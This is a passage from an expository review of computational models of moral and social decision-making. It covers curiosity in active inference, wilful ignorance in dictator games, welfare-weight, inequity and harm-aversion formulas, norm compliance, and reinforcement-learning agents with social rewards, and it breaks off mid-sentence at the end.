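*The Neural Correlates of Novelty and Variability in Human Decision-Making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares active inference with two reinforcement learning models of human choices. The 25 participants collected apples for themselves, which they later exchanged for money. The task was not moral, because their choices affected nobody else.

In each of 120 trials, participants chose between a safe path that always gave 6 apples and a risky path that gave between 0 and 12. The risky path was randomly in a good condition, averaging 9.6 apples, or a bad one, averaging 2.4. In some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the condition before choosing, and they usually did. When they knew the condition was bad, they often tried the risky path early in the experiment but later mostly chose the safe one.

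A person may pay the ranger just to get more apples, so paying is not in itself evidence of curiosity. Someone who knows the averages can expect 6 apples from either path without asking. If they ask, they can take the risky path when it is good and the safe one when it is bad, which averages 7.8 apples before the ranger's fee. The answer is worth 1.8 apples on average and costs one.

Comparing the models is more informative. Active inference fitted participants' choices better than the model-based and model-free learners did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The model-based learner valued the ranger's answer only because it improved the next choice, and the model-free learner had no curiosity either. Active inference, when scoring a choice, also gave credit for learning which condition the path was in on that trial and how many apples each condition tends to give. For Ruth,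 the equivalent would be learning whether Sam is unhappy today and what generally makes him unhappy. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an agent without either kind of curiosity still found the best strategy, but much more slowly.

Neither rival model had a curiosity bonus, however, so the result supports a role for curiosity but does not show that people minimise expected free energy. Zhang and colleagues also gave the reward and each kind of information its own adjustable weight, which makes their model of choice arithmetically the same as a reward plus two curiosity bonuses. They found brain activity that correlated with parts of the model, but the regions involved changed when they corrected for the large number of tests.

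### Choosing not to know

Many people avoid information that has moral implications. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) showed this with a simple game in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One participant, the dictator, chooses between option A, which pays the dictator $6, and option B, which pays the dictator $5. Another participant receives either $1 or $5 but has no say.

In the basic version, the dictator knows that A gives the recipient $1 and B gives $5. In the version with hidden payoffs, there is a 50% chance that the recipient's payoffs are swapped, in which case A is better for both players. The dictator can find out for free by clicking a button.

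*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of dictators chose the fair option, B, in the basic version. When the payoffs were hidden, 44% did not click to reveal them, and 86% of those took the $6. Among dictators who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 25% took the $6. Overall, the share of fair choices in cases of conflict fell to 37%.

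Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether some dictators were just avoiding the effort of a click. They had dictators open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs. Looking and not looking took the same effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Still, 53% chose not to look, and fair choices in cases of conflict fell from 78% to 22%. These percentages are rough because the experiment had only 54 participants, half of them dictators.

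The later *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) confirms the pattern on a larger scale, combining 56 treatment effects from 6,531 participants who made 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

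Results vary widely around the average. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies of the hidden-payoff game. Some studies of Norwegians and of charitable donations found no effect. Small details of the design also matter. In one experiment, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to look than when ignorance was the default.

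### What makes ignorance attractive

Concern for outcomes cannot explain these results. Suppose that a dictator's score is their own payoff plus w times the recipient's. When the dictator knows that interests conflict, B scores 5 + 5w and A scores 6 + w, so B is better if w is above 0.25. When payoffs are hidden, a dictator who doesn't look should choose A and can expect 6 + 3w. If w is above 0.25, a dictator who looks can expect 5.5 + 5w, which is more. If w is lower, looking doesn't change the expected score.

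Since 74% of dictators chose B in the basic version, only about 26% should have had no use for the information, yet 44% did not look. Curiosity makes this harder to explain, because it gives dictators another reason to click, and the click provides a full bit of information.

A model can reproduce this behaviour if its score depends on what the agent believes as well as on what happens. Suppose a dictator has a w of only 0.1 but suffers a penalty of 3 for knowingly leaving the recipient with $1 when the other option would have given $5. In the basic version, A scores 6.1 − 3 = 3.1 and B scores 5.5, so the dictator chooses B and appears generous. With hidden payoffs, choosing A without looking scores 6.3, since the dictator doesn't know that A does any harm. Looking leads to B and 5.5 half the time and to A and 6.5 the other half, for an average of 6. The value of information is therefore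 −0.3. It is negative because the dictator can't ignore the answer without incurring the penalty. A curiosity weight κ above 0.3 would make the dictator look.

The dictator avoids looking only if the penalty is disproportionately small when the dictator is unsure whether A causes harm. If a 50% chance of harm brought half the penalty, choosing A without looking would score only 4.8 and the dictator would look. An artificial agent penalized only for harm it knows about also has a reason to avoid finding out. Making the penalty proportional to the probability of harm removes that reason.

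The model also fits Grossman and Hua's report that people avoid information less often when being fair costs less, since ignorance then saves the dictator less. It predicts that people who care little about the recipient but a lot about not being knowingly unfair will be tempted to stay ignorant. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) likewise proposes that susceptibility to this temptation depends on both concern for others and concern for one's image.

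The penalty has several possible explanations. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or to others. Vu and colleagues also find evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse to protect their self-image. A summary by the British Psychological Society describes two studies that asked participants whether they wanted further information only after they had shown how altruistic they were, when ignorance could no longer serve as an excuse. At that point, 80% were willing to have it.

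Spiekermann raises the possibility that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. They would then be following a lenient norm instead of protecting their image, and the same penalty would fit their behavior equally well. Some participants may also stay ignorant through inattention, which Grossman and Hua think could explain a sizeable share of cases.

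Some people avoid information about payoffs to commit themselves to helping, as in two studies that Grossman and Hua cite. This behaviour is rare, and small changes to the experiment often make it disappear. The penalty for knowingly causing harm does not explain it. One possible explanation is a planner that expects to give in to temptation once it knows what it would lose by helping.

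## Giving weight to other people's welfare

The simplest way to make a planner count other people's gains and losses is to give their welfare a fixed weight in its objective. Other formulas for concern lead to different actions in the same situation. Any of these formulas can also fit the behaviour of someone who doesn't care about others, because people who want to look good or who follow a rule often do what a caring person would do.

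### Three formulas for concern

With a fixed welfare weight w, an agent that receives x while another person receives y scores the result as

U = x + w × y

A w of 0 describes an egoist, and a w of 1 counts both people equally.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes. Qu, Bénistant and Dreher (2022), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in moral choices and moral learning*, describe this inequity aversion as two separate sensitivities, one to having less than the other person (e below) and one to having more (g):

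U = x − e × max(y − x, 0) − g × max(x − y, 0)

Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, define harm aversion as a distaste for harming others. Their formula scores a harmful option against a less harmful one:

V = (1 − h) × (extra money for the agent) − h × (extra harm to the other person)

The harm-aversion parameter h is 0 for someone who ignores the harm and 1 for someone who ignores the money.

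Suppose Ruth has $8 and a stranger has $4. She can take $2 from the stranger, do nothing, give the stranger $2, or pay $1 to have an experimenter give the stranger $8. The table lists the score of each option when w = 0.5, e = 0.8, g = 0.6 and h = 0.7. Harm is the number of dollars the stranger loses, and it is zero if the stranger gains money.

| Option | Ruth, stranger | Own payoff only | Welfare weight | Inequity aversion | Harm aversion |
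|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take $2 | $10, $2 | 10 | 11 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Do nothing | $8, $4 | 8 | 10 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Give $2 | $6, $6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | −0.6 |
| Pay $1 | $7, $12 | 7 | 13 | 3 | −0.3 |

Each formula leads to a different choice. An egoist takes the money, a harm-averse Ruth does nothing, an inequity-averse Ruth splits the total equally, and a Ruth with a welfare weight w above 0.3 pays $1 so that the stranger gains $8. If w is below 0.3, she takes the money instead, so no value of w makes her do nothing or split the total equally.

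Oddly, inequity aversion would lead Ruth to block the stranger's $8 even if it cost her nothing, because she would score 4.8 for allowing it and 5.6 for doing nothing. Harm aversion differs from a welfare weight only because it leaves out the stranger's gains. If gains counted at the same rate as losses, an h of 0.7 would be equivalent to a welfare weight of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and Ruth would pay the $1.

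Donations give some evidence against a fixed weight on money. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021) asked roughly 170 people at each of three stakes to choose, before a lottery draw, what fraction of the prize would go to charity if they won. The average fraction fell as the prize rose from €5 to €1,000, and nobody gave away the whole prize at the highest stake, but the number who gave exactly half hardly changed. With a fixed weight, each euro given costs the donor 1 and is worth w to them, so they should give everything or nothing. Inequity aversion with g above 0.5 predicts an equal split, although it is unclear what equality with a charity means. A welfare weight can also produce partial gifts if each further euro is worth less than the one before.

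### Different weights for different people

Most people care more about a friend than a stranger, so a realistic model needs many welfare weights. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, derive them from a few general principles. Ruth's utility is

U(Ruth) = (1 − c) × R(Ruth) + c × Σ v × R(other person)

Ruth gives a person's welfare, R, a weight of c × v / (1 − c), where c is her overall concern for others and v is how much she values that person.

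Ruth gets v by adding up the weights of the principles that connect her to the person. The principles are kinship, membership of the same group, direct reciprocity (as between friends), indirect reciprocity (belonging to the same wider community of cooperators) and common humanity. A sixth weight, on herself, equals 1 − c. She may also be personally attached to someone, which raises v, or hate them, which lowers it.

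Suppose Ruth's weights are 0.4 for herself, 0.2 for kin, 0.15 for her group, 0.15 for direct reciprocity, 0.05 for indirect reciprocity and 0.05 for everyone. Sam is a friend from her group and a fellow cooperator, so his v is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.4 and his welfare weight is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.6. A cousin from the same group whom she has never met also gets 0.6. Someone with no connection to her gets 0.075.

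Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the utility recursive because one person's utility can include another's. Ruth may value what Sam cares about as well as Sam's welfare. If Sam gives his sister's welfare a weight of 0.5 and Ruth gives Sam's utility a weight of 0.6, the sister's welfare gets a weight of 0.3 in Ruth's utility, even if Ruth has never heard of her. The simulations use a simpler version in which agents value each other's welfare but not what the others care about. They predict the immediate results of their actions and choose by softmax, but do not plan for later repercussions.

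### Learning whom to value

A child who watches Ruth sees her choices but not her weights. In the model, the child infers them by inverse planning, which means asking what goals would make the observed actions sensible. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(weights | choices) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights)

A set of weights becomes more probable (∝ means "is proportional to") if it was plausible beforehand and makes the observed choices likely.

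Suppose the child thinks Ruth is equally likely to put family first, with a welfare weight of 0.6 for relatives and 0.1 for strangers, or to be impartial, with a weight of 0.35 for everyone. Ruth can then bring a gain of 10 to a cousin or 15 to a stranger, and she helps the cousin. With a softmax β of 1, she would do so 99% of the time if she puts family first and 15% of the time if she is impartial. Seeing this choice raises the child's probability for "family first" from 50% to 87%. The child can now predict how Ruth will treat relatives it has never seen her with.

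The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so observing some members teaches it about the rest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its relatives and its own group. It soon inferred their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. It quickly identified the wider community of cooperators but was slower and less accurate at working out who was friends with whom.

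Five hundred decisions is a fairly large number, and the learner was given the six principles, information on how the agents were related, and the exact benefit of each option to each agent. The model it used for inference also generated the decisions it observed. The simulations show that the inference can work under these conditions, but they include no data on how children learn.

A learner can know other people's values without adopting them. The model has two ways for a learner to adopt values. The learner moves its weights towards those of the people it values, starting with a caregiver. It also adjusts its weights to fit its attachments. For example, a father who is prejudiced against gay people and then learns that his child is gay may come to give less weight to the boundary between gay and straight people.

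The second mechanism could change the values of a whole society. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated agents who initially favoured their relatives and their own group. In each generation, some agents became attached to someone at random. Values barely changed when 5% of agents formed such attachments, but when 25% did, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When agents instead became attached to those they usually met, who were mostly from their own group, the same change took about ten generations. The change only happened if agents adjusted their weights to fit their attachments.

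### The price of a stranger's pain

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) measured how people trade money for themselves against pain. Participants chose between options that each combined an amount of money with a number of painful electric shocks, which went to the participant in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. In some choices, participants could earn more money in exchange for more shocks, and in others they could pay for fewer.

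The researchers fitted several models, and the best was the harm-aversion formula with separate values of h for the participant's own shocks and the stranger's. The formula implies a price per shock of h / (1 − h). If a participant's h is 1/3 for their own shocks and 1/2 for a stranger's, the prices are 0.5 and 1. An offer of 7 for ten extra shocks is then worth accepting if the participant receives the shocks (a total price of 5) but not if the stranger does (a total price of 10).

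Fradera (2014) reports in *A shocking result* that the 80 participants who made the choices needed about twice as much money to increase a stranger's pain as to increase their own. If concern for the stranger explains this, the welfare weight for pain is about 2, whereas most theories assume that people value others' welfare no more than their own.

Other experiments have replicated the difference. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), people who had taken a placebo would pay about 10p more per shock to protect a stranger than to protect themselves. The antidepressant citalopram made people more averse to harming both strangers and themselves. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020) describes an online version with imaginary shocks, in which participants chose fewer shocks over more money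 in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% when they were for themselves.

Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, also replicated the difference but found that it depends on who gets the money. Their 63 participants accepted or rejected offers that combined money with a shock. The money and the shock could each go to the participant or to another person. The table shows when someone with a single welfare weight w should accept, if the money is worth m to whoever receives it and the shock is as bad as losing s.

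| Who gets the money | Who gets the shock | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | m > s |
| Participant | Other person | m > w × s |
| Other person | Participant | w × m > s |
| Other person | Other person | m > s |

Participants accepted fewer offers when they got the money and the other person got the shock than when they got both, which implies that w, the weight on the other person's welfare, is above 1. But they accepted the fewest when they got the shock and the other person got the money, which implies that w is below 1, so no single weight fits both results.

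This contradiction would disappear if the other person's pain had a weight above 1 and their money had a separate weight below 1. With those weights, however, participants should have accepted the fewest offers when the other person got both the money and the shock, and they did not. How reluctant a participant was to harm the other person for money also did not predict how willing they were to suffer for that person's benefit. People may use different standards for harming someone, making a sacrifice and deciding on someone's behalf.

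### Artificial agents with social rewards

Researchers have also added social terms to the rewards of artificial agents. In 2020 Julia Haas proposed "moral gridworlds", simple simulated environments in which agents learn to respond to moral considerations through reinforcement learning. In her main example, an agent learns to balance profit against fairness in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split.

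*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compares agents whose rewards represent different moral theories. Each pairing of agents played 10,000 rounds of a game, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The table gives the rewards of four of the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Agent | Both cooperate | Only this agent cooperates | Only this agent defects | Both defect |
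|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs, which amounts to a welfare weight of 1. The equality agent's reward depends only on how equal the payoffs are. The kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating, whatever its partner does. The "deontological" agent loses 5 if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round.

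All these agents are model-free and use both players' last moves as the state. The utilitarian, kindness and deontological agents learned to cooperate every time, so selfish agents exploited them in every run. The equality agent learned to defect against a selfish partner. When paired with another equality agent, it also ended up in mutual defection in half the runs, because mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate.

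Three agents with different rewards therefore behaved identically, so an observer could not have told from these games which of them valued its partner's payoff. Changing the payoffs would distinguish some of them. For example, if cooperation began to hurt both players, the utilitarian agent would eventually learn to stop, while the kindness agent would keep cooperating.

More recent work has put similar terms into agents that plan, such as those of Albarracin and colleagues and of Sanyal.

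### Concern, reputation or rules?

People's motives are hard to infer from a single choice. Suppose Ruth is offered $5 to give a stranger a shock that is as bad for the stranger as losing $8, and she refuses. She may give the stranger's welfare more than 0.625 (5/8) of the weight she gives her own. She may instead care nothing for the stranger but value her reputation at more than $5, or follow a rule against hurting people for money that she would not break for $5. A modeller who assumes that only welfare matters to her will attribute the refusal to concern for the stranger in all three cases.

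The motives come apart when the experimenter changes the situation:

| Change | Concern | Reputation | Rule against harming for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find out what she chose | Still refuses | Accepts | Still refuses |
| The stranger would get ten shocks instead of one | Wants ten times as much money | Depends on what others would think | Wants the same amount |
| She can take a shock in the stranger's place | Does so if w is above 1 | Does so if it impresses someone | The rule does not apply |

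Privacy is the easiest of these to arrange. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), for example, the researchers told participants that their choices in the shock task were anonymous and confidential. Participants who believed this were less likely to be acting for the sake of their reputation, though they may still have wanted to think well of themselves.

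Varying the number of shocks can distinguish concern for the other person from following a rule. A participant who wants a payment of 6 for giving one shock and 15 for giving ten behaves as if they require 1 per shock plus 5 for breaking the rule. The harm-aversion formula includes only a per-shock amount, so fitting it would spread the fixed 5 over the shocks and overstate concern. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest extending their own model to subtract a separate penalty for actions that break a rule.

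In *Social discounting of pain* (2020), participants chose between pain for themselves and pain for another person, with no money involved. They chose the more severe pain for themselves to spare the person closest to them. They treated the fifth-closest person's pain as equal to their own and the 45th-closest person's as less important. These results are hard to reconcile with a welfare weight of 2 for a stranger's pain.

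*Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) describes a version of the experiment in which participants could either gain or lose money. Their extra reluctance to shock a stranger disappeared when they were choosing to avoid a loss, although the shocks were no less painful.

A brain-imaging study that Yu and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. In people who were more reluctant to harm a stranger than themselves, the dorsal striatum, a reward-related brain area, responded less to money earned by shocking the stranger than to money earned by shocking themselves. Differences in the brain's response to the stranger's pain did not predict this reluctance. Together, these results suggest that people are reluctant more because they dislike profiting from someone else's pain than because they value a stranger's comfort above their own. Guilt, expected blame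 or a rule could each explain that dislike.

Some generous choices may be mistakes. *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications* (2015) treats choice as a noisy process that gathers evidence about a weighted sum of both people's payoffs. The model predicts that people who value their own payoffs more will sometimes be generous by mistake. With softmax and a β of 1, for example, Ruth would pick a generous option 27% of the time even if it scored 1 less than the selfish one. The model also explains why generous choices can be slow without assuming a struggle between selfish impulse and reflection. This matters for interpreting the shock experiments, where participants took longer to decide about a stranger's pain. Crockett suggested in a University of Oxford statement that they may have been "making moral calculations".

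In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) propose a test of motive for people and artificial agents. They expect someone who volunteers at a charity only to impress a date to stop when the date leaves or the shifts get longer, and someone with a moral reason to carry on for longer. The test also requires a normal response to the costs of morally neutral activities, to rule out anyone who ignores costs in general.

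Mao and colleagues tried the first part of the test on simulated agents that gather fruit. A tall agent can reach and eat any of the fruit. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit and often needs help to get it. The tall agent loses reward in proportion to how far its recent rewards exceed its partner's, which is the half of inequity aversion that concerns having more. The researchers made helping a bigger sacrifice by widening a desert between the yellow fruit and the red fruit.

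They trained three tall agents, with penalties (g in the formula above) of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with a penalty of 0.75 kept helping more than the one with 0.5, and the one with 0.25 stopped altogether. The training method was model-free. The agents have a memory that lets them adapt to new costs without further training. Agents with such a memory might in principle learn to plan, but the experiment did not test whether these had.

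The researchers did not measure how the agents respond to how demanding neutral activities are, so they draw no conclusion about the agents' morality. Even a complete test would measure the strength of a motive better than its kind. A volunteer who badly wants to impress a date will work long shifts, and one who follows a strict rule to help may ignore how long the shifts are. We would learn more about a volunteer's reasons by checking whether they still help when the date is absent than by lengthening the shift.

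## How norms and conventions enter a plan

Someone who refuses to hurt a stranger for money may be following a norm, which is a shared expectation about what people should do. People usually enforce norms with disapproval or punishment. The general objective represents a norm as the penalty C, but a norm can also change what a planner expects to happen, which options it considers and which habits it learns. These possibilities predict different behaviour when nobody is watching and when the norm changes.

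### Driving on the right and waiting in line

Driving on the right is a convention, a shared solution to a coordination problem that each person prefers to follow if the others do. A driver who only wants to avoid a crash will keep right in a country where most oncoming drivers do, and left where most keep left. The driver's world model is enough to produce this behaviour, without a penalty for breaking a rule.

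Queueing is a norm. Ruth would get her coffee sooner by pushing in, especially when everyone else waits, so self-interest alone won't keep her in line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a view that norms make people accountable to each other, so that the others in the queue may blame Ruth if she pushes in.

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, argues that norms such as fairness and promise-keeping transform situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Albarracin and colleagues used, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If anyone who defects against a cooperator feels a penalty of 3, that choice is worth only 2, so cooperating is better. Defecting is still better against a defector, so a player should cooperate if the other is more than 50% likely to do so. The norm has turned the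 dilemma into a coordination problem, and people who accept the norm may still break it if they expect others to.

Many rules are both norms and conventions. Keeping right, for example, is in Ruth's own interest, and other drivers would blame her for ignoring the rule.

### Four places where a norm can act

Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, place rival explanations of why people obey norms within reinforcement learning. Each explanation becomes a claim about which part of the decision the norm changes. Suppose that people in Ruth's office are expected to wash their own cups, and that washing one costs her 2 in effort. The norm could act on:

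- **The reward.** Leaving a dirty cup feels wrong to Ruth, a penalty of 3, so she washes it. Economic models with "norm-dependent preferences", such as that of Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, work this way.
- **The predicted reactions of others.** Ruth doesn't mind leaving the cup, but a colleague who saw her do it would be annoyed, which she values at −5. She washes the cup if the chance of being seen is above 40%.
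- **The options considered.** Leaving the cup doesn't occur to her, so she never compares it with washing. In moral dilemmas, people may similarly fail to consider harmful actions.
- **The stored value of an action.** Colleagues used to thank Ruth, so washing has a stored value of 4 and leaving the cup has a value of 1. She washes from habit, without planning.

The table shows what each explanation predicts in three situations.

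| Where the norm acts | Nobody can find out | The office drops the norm | Washing would make her miss a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Washes | Stops if the penalty depends on what colleagues expect, and otherwise continues | Leaves the cup |
| Predicted reactions | Leaves the cup | Stops once she hears of the change | Leaves the cup |
| Options considered | Washes | Continues until leaving the cup occurs to her | Washes |
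| Stored value | Washes at first | Stops gradually | Washes at first |

If colleagues stop thanking Ruth, each wash gives a reward of −2. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value of washing falls from 4 to 2.8, 1.84, 1.07 and 0.46, so she washes four more cups before she stops. The same happens if she is always alone in the kitchen and treats being alone as the same state as before.

Changing only whether the agent acts in private therefore distinguishes predicted reactions from the other three explanations, but doesn't distinguish those three from each other. To do that, an experimenter has to change the norm or how much the agent gives up by obeying it.

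If people obey norms from habit, time pressure should make them obey more, because looking up a stored value is faster than planning. Morris and Cushman cite experiments in which people under time pressure were more cooperative and more willing to retaliate, which points to greater obedience to norms more than to greater kindness. The results for generosity are mixed. A better test would vary both the time pressure and the norm. One experiment first tried to teach some participants a norm of competition, and time pressure still made them more cooperative. But the teaching had barely worked, since they contributed only about one cent less, out of 40, than participants who had learned a norm of cooperation.

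Bicchieri also notes that people often follow even important norms automatically, with little thought for the consequences. Either a stored value or a restricted set of options could explain this.

### Conforming to keep others predictable

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, propose that people often conform without seeking approval or fearing punishment. Their argument starts from the energy that the brain uses. The brain constantly predicts what will happen, and it uses energy to process its errors. If Ruth does something that Sam didn't expect, he revises his picture of her and may start to behave differently. She then makes more errors in predicting him, which costs energy and often feels unpleasant. In symbols,

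Ruth's prediction error about Sam ∝ | b − p |

where b lists the features of Ruth's behaviour and p lists the features Sam expects, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. If he expects her to greet him, sit down and ask about his book, and she only sits down, the lists differ in two places. As people learn this relationship, they come to feel uneasy in advance about violating expectations. Theriault and colleagues call this feeling a sense of should.

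The theory differs from one based on punishment when the punishment is predictable. Suppose Sam always shouts at people who arrive late and then forgets about it. Fear of punishment gives Ruth a strong reason to be on time, but under the prediction-error formula she has little reason, because she knows what he will do. Theriault and colleagues accept that such cases exist but think conforming is usually the easier way to keep someone predictable.

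The theory also differs from one based on reputation when Ruth could do better than people expect. If she has always given cheap presents, an expensive one would win approval but surprise everyone. Concern for her reputation would push her to give the expensive present, while the sense of should would push her to give another cheap one. The sense of should would also push her to be rude in a group that expects rudeness.

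If nobody can find out what Ruth does, she violates nobody's predictions, so the formula gives her no reason to conform. She might still feel uneasy if she has learned the relationship too broadly. Theriault and colleagues treat loyalty to a personal value, such as telling people a truth they don't want to hear, as a separate motive. Their theory predicts that when a norm changes, people will follow the new expectations, however arbitrary, as soon as they can work them out.

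The theory offers an explanation for why people obey customs that nobody enforces, such as suppressing a cough in a quiet hallway. But it is harder to refute than the reward accounts. Theriault and colleagues also say that people sometimes benefit from violating expectations, because other people's reactions improve their world model, and that people must balance conformity against other needs. The formula, which they call a simplified sketch, does not determine how much weight each of these gets.

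Westra and Andrews argue in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that several mechanisms probably lead people to follow norms, and that these mechanisms vary between norms and between people.

### Learning which norms exist

An agent can learn a norm from punishment. DeepMind (2022) simulated agents that gathered berries, including a poisonous kind that harmed them only after a delay. These model-free agents learned from scratch to map the pixels they saw to rewarding actions. They became better at avoiding the poisonous berry when other agents punished anyone who ate it, because the punishment came sooner than the harm. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped further by giving the agents more practice in enforcing rules.

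Other simulations, also using reinforcement learning, have let the content of a norm develop along with its enforcement. Each agent learned from public sanctions which behaviours the group disapproved of, and had a motive to sanction the same behaviours. Weak initial patterns of sanctioning grew as more agents joined in, so the group could end up with a norm that no designer had chosen.

More recent agents use Bayes' rule to infer which shared rules best explain people's behaviour, then plan with those norms. This lets them learn a norm without seeing a punishment.

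Suppose Ruth is new to the office and thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a norm of washing cups. She assumes that people wash up 90% of the time if the norm exists and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Each washed cup therefore multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. The odds start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and after five washed cups they are

0.25 × 2.25⁵ ≈ 14.4

which is a probability of about 94%. Then someone leaves a dirty cup. This multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.6, which brings the probability down to 71%. Finally, a colleague frowns at the dirty cup. If a frown is ten times as likely with a norm as without one, the probability rises to 96%.

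The inference depends on what people would do anyway. If Ruth expected people to wash their cups 85% of the time without a norm, five washed cups would raise the probability of a norm only from 20% to 25%. Behaviour is better evidence of a norm when it involves sacrifice or inconvenience. Ruth might also decide to wash her cup by imagining what would happen if everyone left theirs unwashed, which she could do even in an office with no norm.

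Once Ruth believes in the norm, she may comply because she values compliance or because it is in her interest. The next newcomer then counts her washed cup as further evidence of the norm. Norms can sustain themselves this way, but newcomers may become too confident if they treat each cup as independent evidence when people have been copying one another. The same process can also sustain bad norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

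*Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance* (Colombo, 2013) proposes that people's brains produce compliance with social norms by combining a Bayesian system, which learns by inference, with a reinforcement learning system, which learns from reward.

### Knowing a norm and following it

Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025), in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, tested how well people's knowledge of a norm predicts their choices. Pairs of anonymous participants earned points, with each point worth one Swiss franc. One player could then take a bonus of 2, 4 or 6 points, but this left the other with nothing. In a separate task, participants rated how socially appropriate such choices were. They could earn money by matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report the norm instead of their own opinion.

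In one experiment, 72 people did both tasks. They largely agreed that taking the bonus was inappropriate, rating it 0.28 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. They refused the bonus in 47% of trials on average, but the refusal rate varied widely between people, and their ratings did not significantly predict it. In a later experiment with 358 people, those who judged selfishness more harshly were somewhat less selfish. The correlation between their rating of selfish choices and their share of generous choices was −0.36.

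The researchers fitted a formula for how much better refusing the bonus is than taking it. Leaving out an adjustment for how the choice was framed, and with new letters, it is

ΔU = k + s × [ m × min(A, B) + (1 − m) × (B − b) ] − (1 − s) × b

A and B are the players' points and b is the bonus. The constant k is a tendency to be generous whatever the stakes, and s is the weight on social outcomes as opposed to the player's own bonus. The parameter m is 1 for someone who cares only about the worse-off player and 0 for someone who cares only about the total.

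Suppose both players have 4 points, the bonus is 6, k is 0 and s is 0.8. With m at 0.8, ΔU is 1.04, so player A refuses the bonus. With m at 0.2, ΔU is −1.84, so player A takes it, because the bonus is larger than B's loss. The formula covers only immediate payoffs and involves no planning.

Lugrin and colleagues sorted participants into four types by their fitted parameters. In the experiment with 358 people, they then showed each participant how earlier participants had chosen or judged. Some saw unusually generous or selfish choices, and others saw unusually strict or lenient judgments. Participants then made further choices.

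| Type | Share of participants | When they took the bonus | How their choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally selfish | 20% | Nearly always | No significant change |
| Cost-sensitive | 25% | More often when it was large | Moved with others' choices and with strict judgments |
| Efficiency-sensitive | 39% | When it was more than B would lose | Moved with others' choices and with strict judgments |
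| Harm-sensitive | 16% | When B had little to lose | Became more selfish after seeing selfish choices |

The shares come from the earlier experiments. Overall, generous choices became 6.5 percentage points more common after participants saw generous choices and 5.4 points more common after strict judgments. They became 10.7 points less common after selfish choices but only 2.8 points less common after lenient judgments. Lugrin and colleagues report that the harm-sensitive participants, who had been the most generous, reacted most strongly to selfish choices. Their generous choices fell by 19.1 points, compared with an average of 9.3 for the other types.

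Participants were anonymous and nobody could punish them, so they were unlikely to be acting on predictions of how others would react. A better explanation, suggested by the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, is that some people obey a norm only if enough others do, and stop when they learn that others don't. The differences between types are less certain, because harm-sensitive participants had little room to become more generous and selfish participants had little room to become more selfish.

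The experiment also does not show how long the changes last. Calcott and Cushman, in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, compare a model in which others' moral judgments temporarily bias people's choices with one in which the judgments change the values people have learned. If the bias is temporary, participants should return to their old behaviour once they leave the group, whereas changed values would persist.

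### Reading a relationship from a shared burrito

Some norms depend on how close people are. Couples can eat from the same burrito, but colleagues would usually find it awkward. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add this awkwardness to the cost of an action:

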